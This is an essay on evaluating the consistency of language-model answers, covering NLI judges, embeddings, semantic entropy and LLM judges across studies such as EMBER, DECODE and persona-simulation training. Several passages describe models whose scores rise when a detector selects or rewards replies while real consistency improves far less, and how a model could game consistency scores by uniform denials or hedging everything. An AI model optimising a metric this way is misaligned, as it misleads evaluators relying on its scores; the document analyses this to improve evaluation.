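For each of the 31,000 sentences in HedgeTriple, the dataset behind HedgeMPNet, GPT-3.5 wrote four negated versions and two hedged ones. Training pulls the hedged versions towards the original and pushes the negated ones away. This relies on the assumption that "I will probably go to school" is closer in meaning to "I will go to school" than "I will not go to school" is. With "Global warming is real" as the reference, HedgeMPNet lowers the cosine of "Global warming is a hoax" from 0.81 to 0.39 and raises that of "There is no doubt that global warming is real" from 0.78 to 0.85. "There is not enough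 evidence to claim that global warming is real" gets 0.58, between the other two, which seems right.

The assumption works for "probably" but not for every hedge. The list of words the researchers gave GPT-3.5 includes "unlikely", "doubtful" and "impossible". "It is doubtful that I will go to school" is closer to a denial of the original sentence than to a restatement of it, yet the training treats it as a near-copy. The list also includes "certainly" and "undoubtedly", which strengthen a claim.

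The balanced hedges "I may have preferences" and "I may not have preferences" are compatible, and an undecided speaker could say either. By the logic of HedgeTriple, the first belongs near "I have preferences" and the second near "I have no preferences", so the two hedges would be far apart even though they express the same uncertainty.

It is also unclear how much training on hedged sentences helps with hedges. One benchmark in the study uses altered medical statements. A perfect encoder would rank hedged or strengthened versions as most similar to the original, "no evidence" versions next and negated versions last. The rank correlation with this order was 0.16 for MPNet and 0.47 for HedgeMPNet, but 0.53 for a version trained without hedged sentences. The hedged sentences did reduce the loss of performance on general tasks.

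Hedges affect semantic entropy differently, because the method groups answers by mutual entailment and ignores contradiction. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues, 2026) uses such groups to measure a model's confidence in its answers. One of its questions is whose servant Launcelot Gobbo is in a Shakespeare play. The right answer is "Shylock", and "Jessica" is a wrong one.

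Suppose two models don't know the answer. The first guesses, and says "Shylock" six times and "Jessica" four times. Its entropy is 0.67, which gives a rescaled consistency score of 0.71. The second admits all ten times that it doesn't know, but in different words, such as "I'm not sure", "I don't remember that character" and "It could be Shylock, but I can't confirm it". A reader would consider these much the same response. But "I'm not sure" doesn't entail "I don't remember that character", so a strict test of mutual entailment could put all ten answers into separate clusters, which would give a score of 0. If the classifier grouped them all together, the score would be 1. The second model's score depends almost entirely on how the classifier handles non-answers, which an evaluator can check only by reading the clusters.

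### Do LLM judges mark down uncertainty?

EMBER, a benchmark introduced in *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024), tests whether hedges change an LLM judge's verdict when the facts stay the same. Its question-answering part works as follows:

1. The researchers took 2,000 answers by GPT-4 and Microsoft's New Bing that people had already marked as correct or incorrect.
2. GPT-4o rewrote each answer twice, adding an expression of uncertainty such as "I'm not sure" in one version and an expression of confidence in the other. The expressions were ones that language models use often.
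3. People checked that the rewritten answers sounded natural and whether they were correct.
4. An LLM judge received the question, a reference answer and one version of the answer, and decided whether that version was correct.

The table shows how often two of the judges accepted correct answers.

| Judge and source of the answers | No marker | Confident | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, GPT-4 answers | 95.0% | 90.1% | 47.8% |
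| Llama-3-8B, New Bing answers | 92.4% | 87.9% | 66.6% |
| Llama-3-70B, GPT-4 answers | 94.8% | 94.4% | 91.8% |
| Llama-3-70B, New Bing answers | 94.6% | 93.8% | 93.1% |

Uncertain wording made Llama-3-8B, acting as the judge, reject nearly half of GPT-4's correct answers. It also raised the judge's accuracy on GPT-4's wrong answers from 47% to 87%, because the judge became more likely to reject any answer that sounded unsure. Human judges did not show this bias and based their verdicts on whether the answer was right.

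The larger Llama was much less affected, and the same trend with size held across the five judges, though even GPT-4o was noticeably sensitive to such wording. Hedging could also change which of two models a judge preferred. All five judges date from 2024 or earlier, so the 47-point drop is not evidence of what a frontier model would do in late 2026. The trend with size suggests that newer judges would be less biased on this task. Whether the bias has disappeared is unknown, but EMBER's verdict switch rate offers a simple way to check any particular judge. It is the share of verdicts that change, in either direction, when the only difference is an added marker.

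EMBER also tests a different skill from consistency judging, because its judges compare an answer with a reference to decide whether it is correct, while a consistency judge compares two answers with each other. Hedges can cause more errors in the second task, because the prompt may not provide a suitable label for them. SelfCheckGPT has a judge decide whether a sample supports a sentence, and counts "no" as 1. If the sentence is "The capital is Canberra" and the sample is "I'm not sure, but it may be Canberra", a careful judge could answer "no", since the sample offers only weak support. The hedged sample would then get the same score as one that names Sydney.

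### How a candid model loses points

A model that hedges when it is uncertain is answering as an honest speaker should, but its hedges will vary from one answer to the next. All of the methods can count this variation as inconsistency. An NLI judge may label "no" and "may" as contradictory, semantic entropy may split non-answers into separate clusters, and an LLM judge may score lower confidence as disagreement. A model that denies having preferences in the same sentence every time avoids all three problems, whether or not the denial is honest. Developers who chose between models by such a score would reward unjustified certainty.

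The size of this effect depends on the judge and the mix of answers. Negation can also count against the flat model, since its "no" may raise the contradiction score whenever the other text isn't another denial. An evaluator can't assume these two biases cancel out, and has to measure each on the material being evaluated.

Labelling hedges correctly creates the opposite risk, that a model could get a perfect non-contradiction score by hedging everything and never giving a useful answer. "It may be Sydney" and "It may be Canberra", for example, don't contradict each other. Similarly, in MASK, Llama 3.2 1B rarely lied, partly because it rarely committed to anything. The remedy is to report both how often a model makes definite claims and how often those claims conflict, and to count changes in commitment separately from both.

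## How the scores transfer to conversation and to claims a model makes about itself

A judge can do well on minimal pairs and still fail on the text an evaluator wants to score. Most NLI judges were trained on photo captions and short written passages, but evaluators use them on chat logs, explanations, code and a model's remarks about itself. Accuracy usually falls when the kind of text changes, and the judge may flag too many contradictions or too few, depending on the new text.

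### Contradictions in conversation

The closest direct test is an old one. Nie, Williamson and colleagues (2020), in *I like fish, especially dolphins*, introduced DECODE, a dataset of contradictions in dialogue. (Two of them also made ChaosNLI.) The chatbots they studied are long obsolete, but RoBERTa, the main classifier they tested, is still in use as an NLI judge. They proceeded as follows:

1. Crowd workers read part of a conversation between two people and added one or two lines, so that the last line contradicted something earlier. They also marked the lines that it contradicted.
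2. The researchers added an equal number of conversations without a contradiction, taken from the same sources.
3. Other workers chatted with a range of chatbots, sometimes trying to provoke contradictions, and marked any they noticed. This gave a second test set of 764 dialogues, half of which end with the chatbot contradicting itself. Three more people checked each dialogue.
4. The researchers trained RoBERTa on different datasets and compared the resulting classifiers on both test sets.

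In one of the chatbot dialogues, the bot says it is a stay-at-home mom. When the person asks how many kids it has, it replies that it doesn't have any yet.

The classifier compared the last line with each earlier line by the same speaker, and the dialogue's score was the highest contradiction probability. The table shows the percentage of correct verdicts, where guessing would give 50%. Dialogue NLI is an earlier dataset, generated partly automatically from conversations between people with assigned personas. ANLI consists of pairs that people wrote to fool existing classifiers, and the researchers used its third round, which includes some dialogue.

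| Training data | Crowd-written contradictions | Chatbot contradictions |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI and MultiNLI | 77.4 | 73.2 |
| Dialogue NLI | 76.5 | 75.3 |
| ANLI, third round | 81.6 | 70.5 |
| All of the above | 86.7 | 77.4 |
| DECODE | 93.2 | 84.7 |
| All of the above and DECODE | 94.2 | 83.6 |

The first column favours training on DECODE, because the same kind of workers wrote the training and test dialogues. The second column is a fairer comparison, since none of the classifiers had trained on chatbot contradictions. Training on DECODE still gave 84.7%, compared with 73.2% for SNLI and MultiNLI. Dialogue NLI helped surprisingly little for a dataset drawn from conversations. It covers only personal facts from one source, whereas people and chatbots also contradict themselves about events, opinions and logical implications.

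The classifier trained on SNLI and MultiNLI was also often right for the wrong reason. Nie and colleagues computed a stricter score that counts a verdict as correct only if the classifier also identifies exactly the earlier lines that the last line contradicts. On the crowd-written dialogues, this lowered the classifier's score from 77.4% to 47.7%, while answering "no contradiction" every time would have scored 50%. The classifier trained on DECODE got 80.9% on the stricter score.

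Giving a classifier the whole conversation at once raised accuracy on the crowd-written test to 96.9% but lowered it to 70.0% on the chatbot dialogues. When the researchers removed the contradictions by deleting the lines that the last line contradicted, this classifier was right on only 34.4% of the edited dialogues, compared with 78.4% for the version that compared lines in pairs. This suggests that accuracy fell on the chatbot dialogues because the whole-conversation classifier had learned to recognise the kind of last line that crowd workers write when asked for a contradiction, much as hypothesis-only classifiers do with SNLI.

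Comparing lines in pairs leaves out what the other speaker said, so the judge may not know what "it" refers to. False alarms also become more likely as a conversation gets longer, because a false alarm against any earlier line is enough to flag the new one. If a judge wrongly flags 2% of compatible pairs, and its mistakes are independent, it will wrongly flag about 18% of lines that follow 10 others and 45% of lines that follow 30.

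### When contradictions are rare

Half of the dialogues in the balanced test end in a contradiction, but contradictions are much rarer in ordinary chat. Nie and colleagues therefore ran their detectors on the full chatbot logs, which contain 8,933 utterances and 381 contradictions, a base rate of 4.3%. The best detector, which was trained on DECODE, had a recall (sensitivity) of 74% and a precision of 24%. It found about 283 of the 381 contradictions and also flagged about 900 utterances that did not count as contradictions.

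The low base rate explains most of this. If the detector caught the same 74% of contradictions in the balanced test, its accuracy of 84.7% implies that it correctly left about 95% of the other dialogues unflagged. These rates give a precision of about 94% when half of the cases are contradictions. At a base rate of 4.3%, they give about 40%. (The figure would be higher if the 8,933 utterances include the human side of the conversations, which the detector did not have to score.)

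The actual precision was lower still, so the ordinary utterances were probably harder to judge than the ones in the balanced test. Some of the false alarms may also have been reasonable. The detector flagged 74.3% of the utterances that all three annotators called contradictions, which matches its overall recall, so the 381 are presumably the unanimous cases. If so, a flagged utterance that only one or two annotators found contradictory would count as a false alarm.

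An evaluator who cites individual answers flagged by this detector as proof that a model contradicts itself would therefore be wrong about three times in four. An evaluator who knows the detector's errors on similar material can correct the overall contradiction rate, but still can't tell which flags are right.

### Why averages can still rank chatbots

Despite its low precision, the detector was fairly good at comparing chatbots. Nie and colleagues calculated the detector's average contradiction score for each bot that had produced at least 180 utterances, and compared it with the share of the bot's utterances that people had marked as contradictions. The correlation was 0.81, so the average score accounts for about two thirds of the variation in that share between bots.

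These two results are compatible because false alarms can raise every bot's average by a similar amount. Suppose a detector flags 74% of contradictions and 10% of everything else. If one bot contradicts itself in 2% of its utterances and another in 10%, the detector flags 11% of the first bot's utterances and 16% of the second's. Both rates are far too high, but they still rank the bots correctly.

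The bots' ranking can change if their false alarm rates differ. If the first bot's style raised its false alarm rate to 17%, the detector would flag 18% of its utterances, and the bot would look worse than one that contradicts itself five times as often. There is some sign of such differences in the DECODE logs, where the detector flagged 5.5% of the utterances written by people but at least 10% of the chatbot utterances that did not count as contradictions. A correlation measured on one group of chatbots is therefore weak evidence about models that write differently, such as one that adds a disclaimer to most of its answers.

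### Choosing replies by the score

Nie and colleagues also used the detector to improve BlenderBot, a chatbot with 2.7 billion parameters. BlenderBot produced several candidate replies, and the system lowered the rank of those the detector flagged. The table compares how the detector and human annotators labeled the chosen replies.

| How the reply was chosen | Flagged by the detector | Contradictory according to people |
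|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 38.1% | 38.3% |
| Beam search, then the detector | 22.7% | 32.0% |
| Random sampling | 29.0% | 31.8% |
| Random sampling, then the detector | 1.1% | 25.6% |

The rates are high because half of the conversations came from points where the bot had contradicted itself. Before the detector was used to choose replies, it found about as many contradictions as the human judges did. Once it was used to choose among randomly sampled replies, the rate of contradictions it found fell by 96%, while the rate the humans found fell by only 19%. Beam search, which looks for the most probable replies, produced candidates that were mostly rewordings of each other, so often the detector flagged all of them. Random sampling produced more varied candidates, so the system could nearly always find one that the detector accepted.

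A reply can go unflagged because it is consistent or because the detector misses a contradiction in it. If 36 of 40 candidate replies contradict something the bot has said, a detector that catches 74% of contradictions misses about nine of them. Even if it accepts all four consistent replies, roughly two thirds of the unflagged candidates are contradictions. This may be why so many contradictions remained, although the researchers did not test the explanation. They warned that the 1.1% was probably too optimistic because the same detector had both selected and scored the replies.

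The warning also applies to training. In *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) used an LLM judge's consistency score as the reward for training Llama-3.1-8B to play patients, students and chat partners. The score rose by 21% to 59%, depending on the role. They report that people's ratings of the trained model's dialogues also improved, but this check covered only ten dialogues. DECODE shows that a real improvement can be much smaller than the rise in the score. A consistency score is better evidence about a model that nobody has selected or trained to do well on it.

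### Explanations, code and clipped sentences

Recent studies have used NLI judges on other kinds of text, with errors in different directions. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) examined the explanations LLM judges write when comparing two responses, A and B. An NLI judge took each explanation as the premise and tested three hypotheses: that A is better, that B is better and that they are equally good. The hypothesis with the highest entailment probability was taken as the verdict the explanation supports. This task is easier to check than contradiction because a person can read the explanation and name the verdict.

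The NLI judge recovered the writer's verdict 81% to 87% of the time on explanations that people wrote in English, Norwegian and Urdu. It agreed with human readers on 72% of 390 explanations that LLM judges wrote in the same languages (a kappa of 0.58). Two human readers agreed with each other on 92% of the explanations they both read. The NLI judge was more reliable when it was more confident. It agreed with people on 84% of explanations when its highest probability was at least 0.5, and on 61% otherwise.

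The errors also depended on which model wrote the text. Agreement with people was 95% for explanations by Gemini 2.5 Pro and 54% for those by Qwen3-32B. With only 24 to 39 explanations per model, the exact figures are uncertain, but a gap this large could easily distort a ranking of models by consistency.

The NLI judge also falsely made models look less coherent when they were mistaken. It rated explanations as matching the LLM judge's own verdict 79% of the time when that verdict was right and 70% when it was wrong. Human readers found no such gap, with 85% for right verdicts and 87% for wrong ones. The models had justified their wrong verdicts as clearly as their right ones, but the classifier was less accurate on the justifications for wrong verdicts.

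NLI judges often make program code look more consistent than it is. In *Functional Entropy*, Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) generated 11 solutions to each of 1,711 programming problems and used microsoft/deberta-large-mnli to group the solutions by meaning. For more than 80% of the Python and SQL problems, the judge put all 11 solutions in one cluster, even when the programs did different things. A single cluster has zero entropy, so these problems get a perfect consistency score.

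For four of the five models, semantic entropy therefore distinguished correct Python programs from incorrect ones hardly better than chance, with AUROCs of 0.50 to 0.53. The AUROC for the other model was 0.74. The non-contradiction probability, from the same classifier, did better on Python, at 0.70 to 0.71. It keeps small differences in probability that clustering discards. For instance, two pairs with contradiction probabilities of 0.02 and 0.20 might both end up in the same cluster, but the second still lowers the average.

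The entropy score's AUROC on Python rose to between 0.83 and 0.86 when an LLM judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, replaced the classifier. The judge decided whether two programs would always give the same output. Bouchard and colleagues checked its decisions by running programs from its clusters. In at least 93% of the clusters with more than one program, all the programs gave the same results (for SQL, this means only that they all passed or all failed). The judge also put some equivalent programs in different clusters, which would make a model look less consistent than it is. The entropy formula was therefore sound, and most of the problem came from the tool that decided which answers were the same.

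Clipped sentences cause the opposite error. Adeyemi, Rossi and Dernoncourt (2026), in *CAVEWOMAN*, studied the effects of making language models read or write in a telegraphic style to save money. To test their NLI judge, a DeBERTa classifier, they built 70 pairs of supposedly equivalent texts for each level of compression and counted how often the judge failed to find entailment in both directions.

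| What the compression leaves | Equivalent pairs the judge rejected |
|---|---|
| Most words, without articles, prepositions, conjunctions and modal verbs | 2.9% |
| Nouns, verbs and numbers | 28.6% |
| Nouns and numbers | 50.0% |

These false negatives are failures to recognise agreement, not missed contradictions. They matter for semantic entropy, which would put a full sentence and its shortened version in different clusters. A model that varies between short and full answers could therefore look inconsistent even when its answers mean the same thing.

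The figures probably overstate the judge's errors, though, because compression can change the meaning. Even the mildest filter removes "no" and "may", which turns both "I have no preferences" and "I may have preferences" into "I have preferences". The second filter also removes "not". If the 70 pairs included sentences like these, some of the judge's rejections were correct. The 2.9% represents only two of the 70 pairs. The safest conclusion is that mutual entailment becomes unreliable as answers get more fragmentary, and that the exact rates apply only to this classifier and these artificial pairs.

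### What changes when the model talks about itself

There appears to be no public dataset of labelled contradictions in models' statements about themselves, although a small or recent one may exist. The error rates of NLI judges, embeddings and LLM judges on such text are therefore unknown, and evaluators have to extrapolate from results on other text.

The closest measurement to a test of claims a model makes about itself concerns personal statements in dialogue. *TRUE* (2022) compares tools that check whether a text is faithful to its source. One of them, a large NLI classifier that used the entailment probability as its score, had AUROCs of 88 and 93 (out of 100) on two fact-checking datasets, but between 73 and 83 on three dialogue datasets. *TRUE* also reports a manual review of examples that at least one of the three best tools got wrong. In 10 of the 62 dialogue replies among them,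 a tool had wrongly marked a personal statement as inconsistent. One reply correctly summarised a passage about cognitive behavioural therapy and then added "so I'm going to try that for now".

A source about therapy cannot entail what the speaker plans to do, so a low entailment score is expected. A contradiction-based score might not have this problem, because the remark doesn't conflict with anything. But the result shows that first-person remarks, which assistants make often, can lower a score for reasons unrelated to consistency.

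Several features of self-referential text could cause further errors. The most basic is the word "I", which a judge that assumes reference determinacy takes to mean the same speaker in the same role. Models are also unreliable about who they are. When tested with prompts designed to make them misstate their identity, models in *STEMMA* (2026) claimed to come from another company, most often one such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. If a model names two different makers under the same conditions, its answers do contradict each other.

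Stock disclaimers such as "As an AI, I don't have feelings, and I can't form personal opinions" contain several negations, so an NLI judge may label harmless remarks like "I think the second draft is clearer" as contradicting them. Two disclaimers can also share most of their words but differ on the one point the evaluation is testing, and an embedding-based metric would score them as nearly identical.

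An assistant's abilities often depend on the tools available to it. "I can't browse the web" may be true in one conversation and false in another where the developer has connected a search engine. The same applies to opening files, running code and remembering earlier chats. Tests built on fixed facts don't measure how well a judge handles this kind of change.

A model may also describe its abilities wrongly because it can't judge them accurately. *The Self-Execution Benchmark* (2025) asked models to write a multiple-choice question that they would probably get wrong. Nearly all of them wrote factual questions that they could clearly answer. They were also poor at predicting whether they would refuse a request. Later models may judge their abilities better. But when a model says "I can't answer questions like that" and then answers one, a mistake about its own abilities explains the contradiction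 at least as well as a lie.

Role-play makes it harder to decide what counts as consistent. In the persona study, an LLM judge (Llama-70B) compared each line with the earlier ones, and its verdicts matched people's ratings 90% to 94% of the time. This suggests that LLM judges can handle first-person text when the speaker keeps one role throughout. The agreement rate is weaker evidence because most of the lines were consistent, so a judge that usually answers "consistent" will often be right. Evaluators also need to account for sincere change. A simulated patient who feels hopeless at the start and somewhat better after counselling may be behaving realistically, and Abdulhai and colleagues acknowledge that their scores might penalise such justified shifts.

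Revised answers raise a similar problem outside role-play. If a user points out an error and the assistant corrects it, the new answer contradicts the old one. A score that counts the correction as a fault favours a model that sticks to its first answer, whether or not that answer was right.

### Six constructed pairs

In each invented pair below, one model makes both statements. The correct label takes into account the circumstances in brackets, which a judge that sees only the two sentences would not know. Nobody appears to have measured these errors on self-referential text, so the last column gives the reason for expecting them.

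| Statements | Right label | Likely error | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I was made by Google." / "I was made by Anthropic." (same settings, no assigned role) | Contradiction | Embedding similarity stays high | Extended from a measurement: encoders barely reacted to replaced names in translations |
| "I don't have political opinions." / "I think your second draft is clearer." | Neutral | An NLI judge sees a contradiction because of "don't" | Inferred from the link between negation and contradiction in training data |
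| "I can't check today's weather." (no search tool) / "I checked, and it's raining in Leeds." (search tool connected) | Neutral | Any judge that doesn't know about the tools sees a contradiction | Inferred |
| "I grew up on a farm." (playing a character) / "I'm an AI, so I had no childhood." (out of character) | Neutral | Any judge that doesn't know about the role sees a contradiction | Inferred |
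| "I can't open that file." / "I was wrong, I can open it." | Contradiction, openly corrected | The score counts it like an unexplained contradiction | Inferred; the persona researchers raise a similar concern |
| "I remember nothing from earlier chats." / "Last week you told me your sister was moving." (same settings) | Contradiction | An NLI judge answers "neutral" because the sentences share few words | Inferred from the word-overlap shortcut |

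The first and last pairs would make a model look too consistent, and the other four would make it look too inconsistent. The balance depends on the questions. Questions to one plain assistant about its maker and its memory might leave real contradictions undetected, while a set that mixes personas and tools would probably produce many false ones. An LLM judge that receives the system prompt, the list of tools and the surrounding conversation has enough information to get all six pairs right, but the evaluator has to test whether a given judge uses it.

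Evaluators can check some of a model's claims about itself without comparing its statements. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) scores a model's self-reports against its measured behaviour. In one task, the researchers give a model an original prompt and an edited version, and record whether its answer changes. They then ask the model separately whether the edit would change its answer, and mark this prediction right or wrong. The method works for claims about abilities and conduct, which other people can observe. It helps much less with "I have no preferences" if the claim is about an inner state, and for such claims evaluators have to rely on consistency and other indirect evidence.

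## How the scores compare with human ratings

Most researchers test a consistency score by checking whether it picks out wrong answers. A few have asked people to rate the same texts and compared the ratings with the score. The correlations they report range from zero to about 0.9. The correlation seems to depend on the length of the texts, the exact question people answered, and the share of pairs that were easy to rate.

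### Ten responses to each of a hundred prompts

Wu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating LLM Consistency*, argue that consistency is a separate property from accuracy and that human judgement should be the standard for it. (They are not the team that developed C3.) Their study had four steps:

1. They chose 100 prompts. Half were questions about short stories from CoQA, a reading-comprehension dataset. The other half came from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real conversations with chatbots.
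2. They divided the prompts among three small open models and generated ten responses to each. This gave 1,000 responses and 4,500 pairs, 2,938 of them distinct.
3. They recruited 2,976 people in the United States. Each rated five pairs for similarity in meaning, from 0 (completely dissimilar) to 5 (completely equivalent), which made 14,880 ratings.
4. For each pair, they dropped the highest and lowest ratings and averaged the rest. Ratings of 2, 3, 3, 4 and 5 give a similarity of 3.33.

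If $s(r_i, r_j)$ is the similarity of two responses, the human consistency score of response $r_i$ is its average similarity to the other nine:

$$C(r_i) = \frac{1}{9}\sum_{j \neq i} s(r_i, r_j)$$

A prompt's score is the average of $C$ over its ten responses.

Wu and colleagues compared the similarity ratings with four automatic measures. BLEU and ROUGE count shared words and phrases. BERTScore uses embeddings to match the words of one text with those of the other. USE (the Universal Sentence Encoder) is an embedding model from 2018. The table shows Spearman correlations, which measure how closely two scores agree on the order of the pairs.

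| Model | Prompts | BERTScore | BLEU | ROUGE | USE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | CoQA | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Real users | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | CoQA | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Real users | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Mistral 7B | CoQA | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.53 |
| Mistral 7B | Real users | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
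| All | Both | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.75 |

The correlations were much lower on real prompts for Gemma and Llama, but hardly lower for Mistral. Answer length may explain the difference. Gemma's and Llama's answers to the CoQA questions averaged about 19 tokens (words or pieces of words), while Mistral's averaged 49, about as long as Llama's answers to real users. USE had the highest correlation overall but the lowest of the four measures for Mistral, so the best measure for one model may not be the best for another.

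Semantic entropy gives no score for a single pair, so Wu and colleagues compared it with people's ratings only at the level of responses and prompts. They formed the clusters with roberta-large-mnli, a classifier still in use. At the prompt level, semantic entropy correlated with the human scores less well than USE did. The comparison is somewhat unfair to semantic entropy, the only method in the study that used an NLI judge. People rate a pair of answers that differ in one unimportant detail 4 out of 5, whereas a strict entailment test may put them in separate clusters and ignore what they share.

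USE's correlation rose to 0.81 when Wu and colleagues averaged over pairs. They got about the same correlation, 0.82, with a method that never compares two responses. For each response, the method combines 16 measures of how uncertain the model was about each next word, using weights fitted to the human ratings.

### What a correlation of 0.8 can hide

A method can predict ratings of agreement without comparing any answers, probably because prompts differ so much in how consistent their answers are. Wu and colleagues point out that a question about where the first modern Olympics took place will get more consistent answers than one about how language models can help in daily life. A method that only detects open-ended prompts will therefore correlate well with people's ratings across a mixed set, even if it can't identify which two answers to the same prompt conflict.

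Identical responses probably raised the correlations too, since any sensible measure gives a pair of identical texts its top score. Wu and colleagues did not show people these pairs, but their description suggests that the correlations include them, covering all 4,500 pairs. Distinct pairs made up 52% of the total for Gemma, 56% for Llama and 89% for Mistral. Gemma and Llama, which produced the most identical responses, had the highest correlations on CoQA.

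Identical pairs can greatly inflate the correlation between a measure and human ratings. Suppose that half of all pairs are identical and get the maximum score from both the human raters and the measure, while the other half get random scores from the measure, unrelated to the human ratings. The Spearman correlation over all pairs is still about 0.86. An evaluator who saw only that number would think the measure was good, even though it was useless on the pairs that differ, which are the only ones that need a measure.

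Averaging over systems has a similar effect, which is why DECODE's detector could rank chatbots fairly well even though most of its flags on full chat logs were wrong.

The human ratings in the Wu study also measured similarity, and a contradiction can be quite similar to the statement it contradicts. In the instructions, birds flying out of a nest and birds flying into it were an example of a 2, for texts that share some details. A woman playing the violin and a young lady who enjoys listening to the guitar were an example of a 1, for texts on the same topic. Two texts that conflict can therefore score higher than two that are compatible, while an evaluator looking for contradictions needs the conflicting texts to score lower. An encoder that gives "I have preferences" and "I have no preferences" a fairly high similarity might even match the human ratings.

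The study includes no human ratings of self-referential text. Wu and colleagues first drew 100 real prompts and removed 48 of them by hand. They removed fourteen about code because participants might not understand the answers. They also removed nine about the language model itself, the kind that evaluators of self-reports care about, and gave no reason.

### Short answers and clinical summaries

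NLI did much better in *Improving Consistency in Large Language Models through Chain of Guidance* (2025), by Raj, Gupta and colleagues. They wrote four rewordings of each question in TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. In their method, Chain of Guidance, a model answers each version, shortens the answers to one or two words, and picks the best answer for each version from the resulting list. Three volunteers each labelled 100 pairs of answers from text-davinci-003, a 2022 OpenAI model, as consistent if the two answers meant the same thing and inconsistent otherwise.

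The volunteers agreed with each other very well (a kappa of 0.9). The correlation with their labels was 0.73 for an NLI entailment score, 0.55 for a classifier trained to detect paraphrases, and 0.26 for ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap.

These conditions favour an NLI judge because the answers were short and the volunteers judged whether two answers were equivalent, which is very close to what mutual entailment tests. But this rule counts two compatible answers with different meanings as inconsistent, so the 0.73 doesn't show how well an NLI judge separates contradictions from harmless differences.

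Word overlap did far worse here than in the Wu study, where ROUGE was nearly as good as USE. The difference probably comes from the prompts. When a model answers the same prompt ten times, answers that agree tend to share their wording, but rewording the question makes them more likely to use different words.

Raj and colleagues found that BERTScore gave high values that barely varied between models, and moved it to an appendix. In the Wu study, it correlated fairly well with human ratings overall (0.71). These findings can both be right because a Spearman correlation depends only on the order of the scores. Values of 0.90, 0.91 and 0.92 in the right order correlate perfectly with human ratings of 0, 3 and 5, but anyone reading the scores would conclude that the three pairs were equally consistent.

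*Faithful by Design* (Williams, 2026), a study of clinical trial summaries, reports a correlation at the other end of the range. It compares each summary with its source rather than one answer with another, but it uses the same kind of tool. A small DeBERTa classifier took the trial record as the premise and each sentence of the summary as a hypothesis. One annotator scored 51 summaries from 1 to 3 (best) on six aspects of faithfulness. The mean entailment probability correlated with the annotator's overall score at 0.30 (95% interval 0.03 to 0.53). This was the best of three NLI measures, so some of the correlation may be luck.

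Unsupported claims were the most common fault in the summaries, with an average score of 1.55. Their correlation with entailment was −0.06, effectively zero. Williams suggests that a plausible claim that doesn't conflict with the trial record can get a normal entailment score even when nothing in the record supports it.

The contradiction probabilities correlated most strongly with selective reporting, with an interval of 0.22 to 0.66. Williams takes this to mean that contradiction scores are sensitive to one-sided summaries. But a 3 on this aspect means a balanced summary, so if the scale runs as described, the more balanced summaries surprisingly had higher contradiction scores. This may be because a balanced summary reports what the treatment did not achieve, and the classifier reacts to the negations. That is only a guess, since the data cover just 51 summaries and one annotator.

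Given these differences, the three studies are compatible. Automatic scores follow human ratings fairly closely when texts are short and people judge whether they mean the same thing, and less closely as texts get longer and more varied. None of the three studies had people pick out contradictions between a model's answers, so even the highest correlations are only indirect evidence that the scores can detect them.

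### Do the clusters match people's clusters?

Semantic entropy depends on grouping answers by meaning, which people can also do. McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, collected 131 questions with several correct answers, such as "Name a continent on Earth". GPT-4o-mini answered each question 100 times, and one person grouped the answers by meaning. The table shows how often each automatic method matched that person's judgment of whether two answers belonged together.

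| Method | Questions whose answers had several meanings | Questions whose answers all meant the same |
|---|---|---|
| NLI judge (DeBERTa-v3-base) | 85% | 89% |
| LLM judge (GPT-4o-mini) | 84% | 80% |
| Embeddings, distance cut-off 0.05 | 82% | 77% |
| Embeddings, distance cut-off 0.15 | 66% | 76% |
| Embeddings, no fixed cut-off | 69% | 60% |

The NLI judge did at least as well as the LLM judge by this measure, but the LLM judge did better on one of the other two measures that McCabe and colleagues report. The distance in the table is 1 minus the cosine similarity. Tripling the distance cut-off puts answers with different meanings in the same cluster and lowers the embedding method's score in the first column by 16 points. An evaluator would have to choose the cut-off without knowing the correct clusters.

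Every separation in the last column is an error. The NLI judge separated 11% of pairs and the LLM judge 20%. A nine-to-one split among ten answers also separates 20% of pairs (9 of 45), and it lowers the rescaled semantic entropy score from 1 to 0.86. A model that had given the same answer every time would therefore appear inconsistent.

The opposite error is to merge answers that differ, which hides a real change of answer. Chejarla (2026), in *Anchor and Check*, used a smaller DeBERTa classifier to compare short answers to factual questions. It merged 9,812 pairs. One rater checked a random 200 of them and judged 175 acceptable (such as "yale" and "yale university"), 9 debatable and 16 (8%) clearly wrong. Given the sample size, the true rate of clearly wrong merges is probably between 5% and 13%. Ten of the 16 joined two different names, such as "kiwano" and "kiwi", which are different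 fruits.

Chejarla expects a larger classifier to avoid most of these mistakes. With the one tested, entailment did worse than checking whether two answers matched after removing punctuation and articles, lowering the AUROC for detecting wrong answers by 1.1 to 2.6 points for every method that relied on agreement. Plain string matching may therefore work better for names, dates and numbers.

### Do LLM judges solve the problem?

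On a narrow, well-defined question, recent LLM judges agree with people about as well as people agree with each other. In *FPCO-Dialog*, Ma, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested how models that read images respond when a user repeatedly misdescribes a picture, for instance by calling a train a bus. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro judged whether each response corrected the mistake. Two of the researchers labelled 360 responses without seeing those verdicts. Kappa ranged from 0.83 to 0.86 between a person and a judge, and was 0.86 between the two people.

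This judging task is much easier than finding contradictions. The judge knew whether the question contained a false description, had the correct version beside it, and only had to check whether the response corrected the mistake. Someone checking a model's answers for consistency usually doesn't know in advance where a conflict might be.

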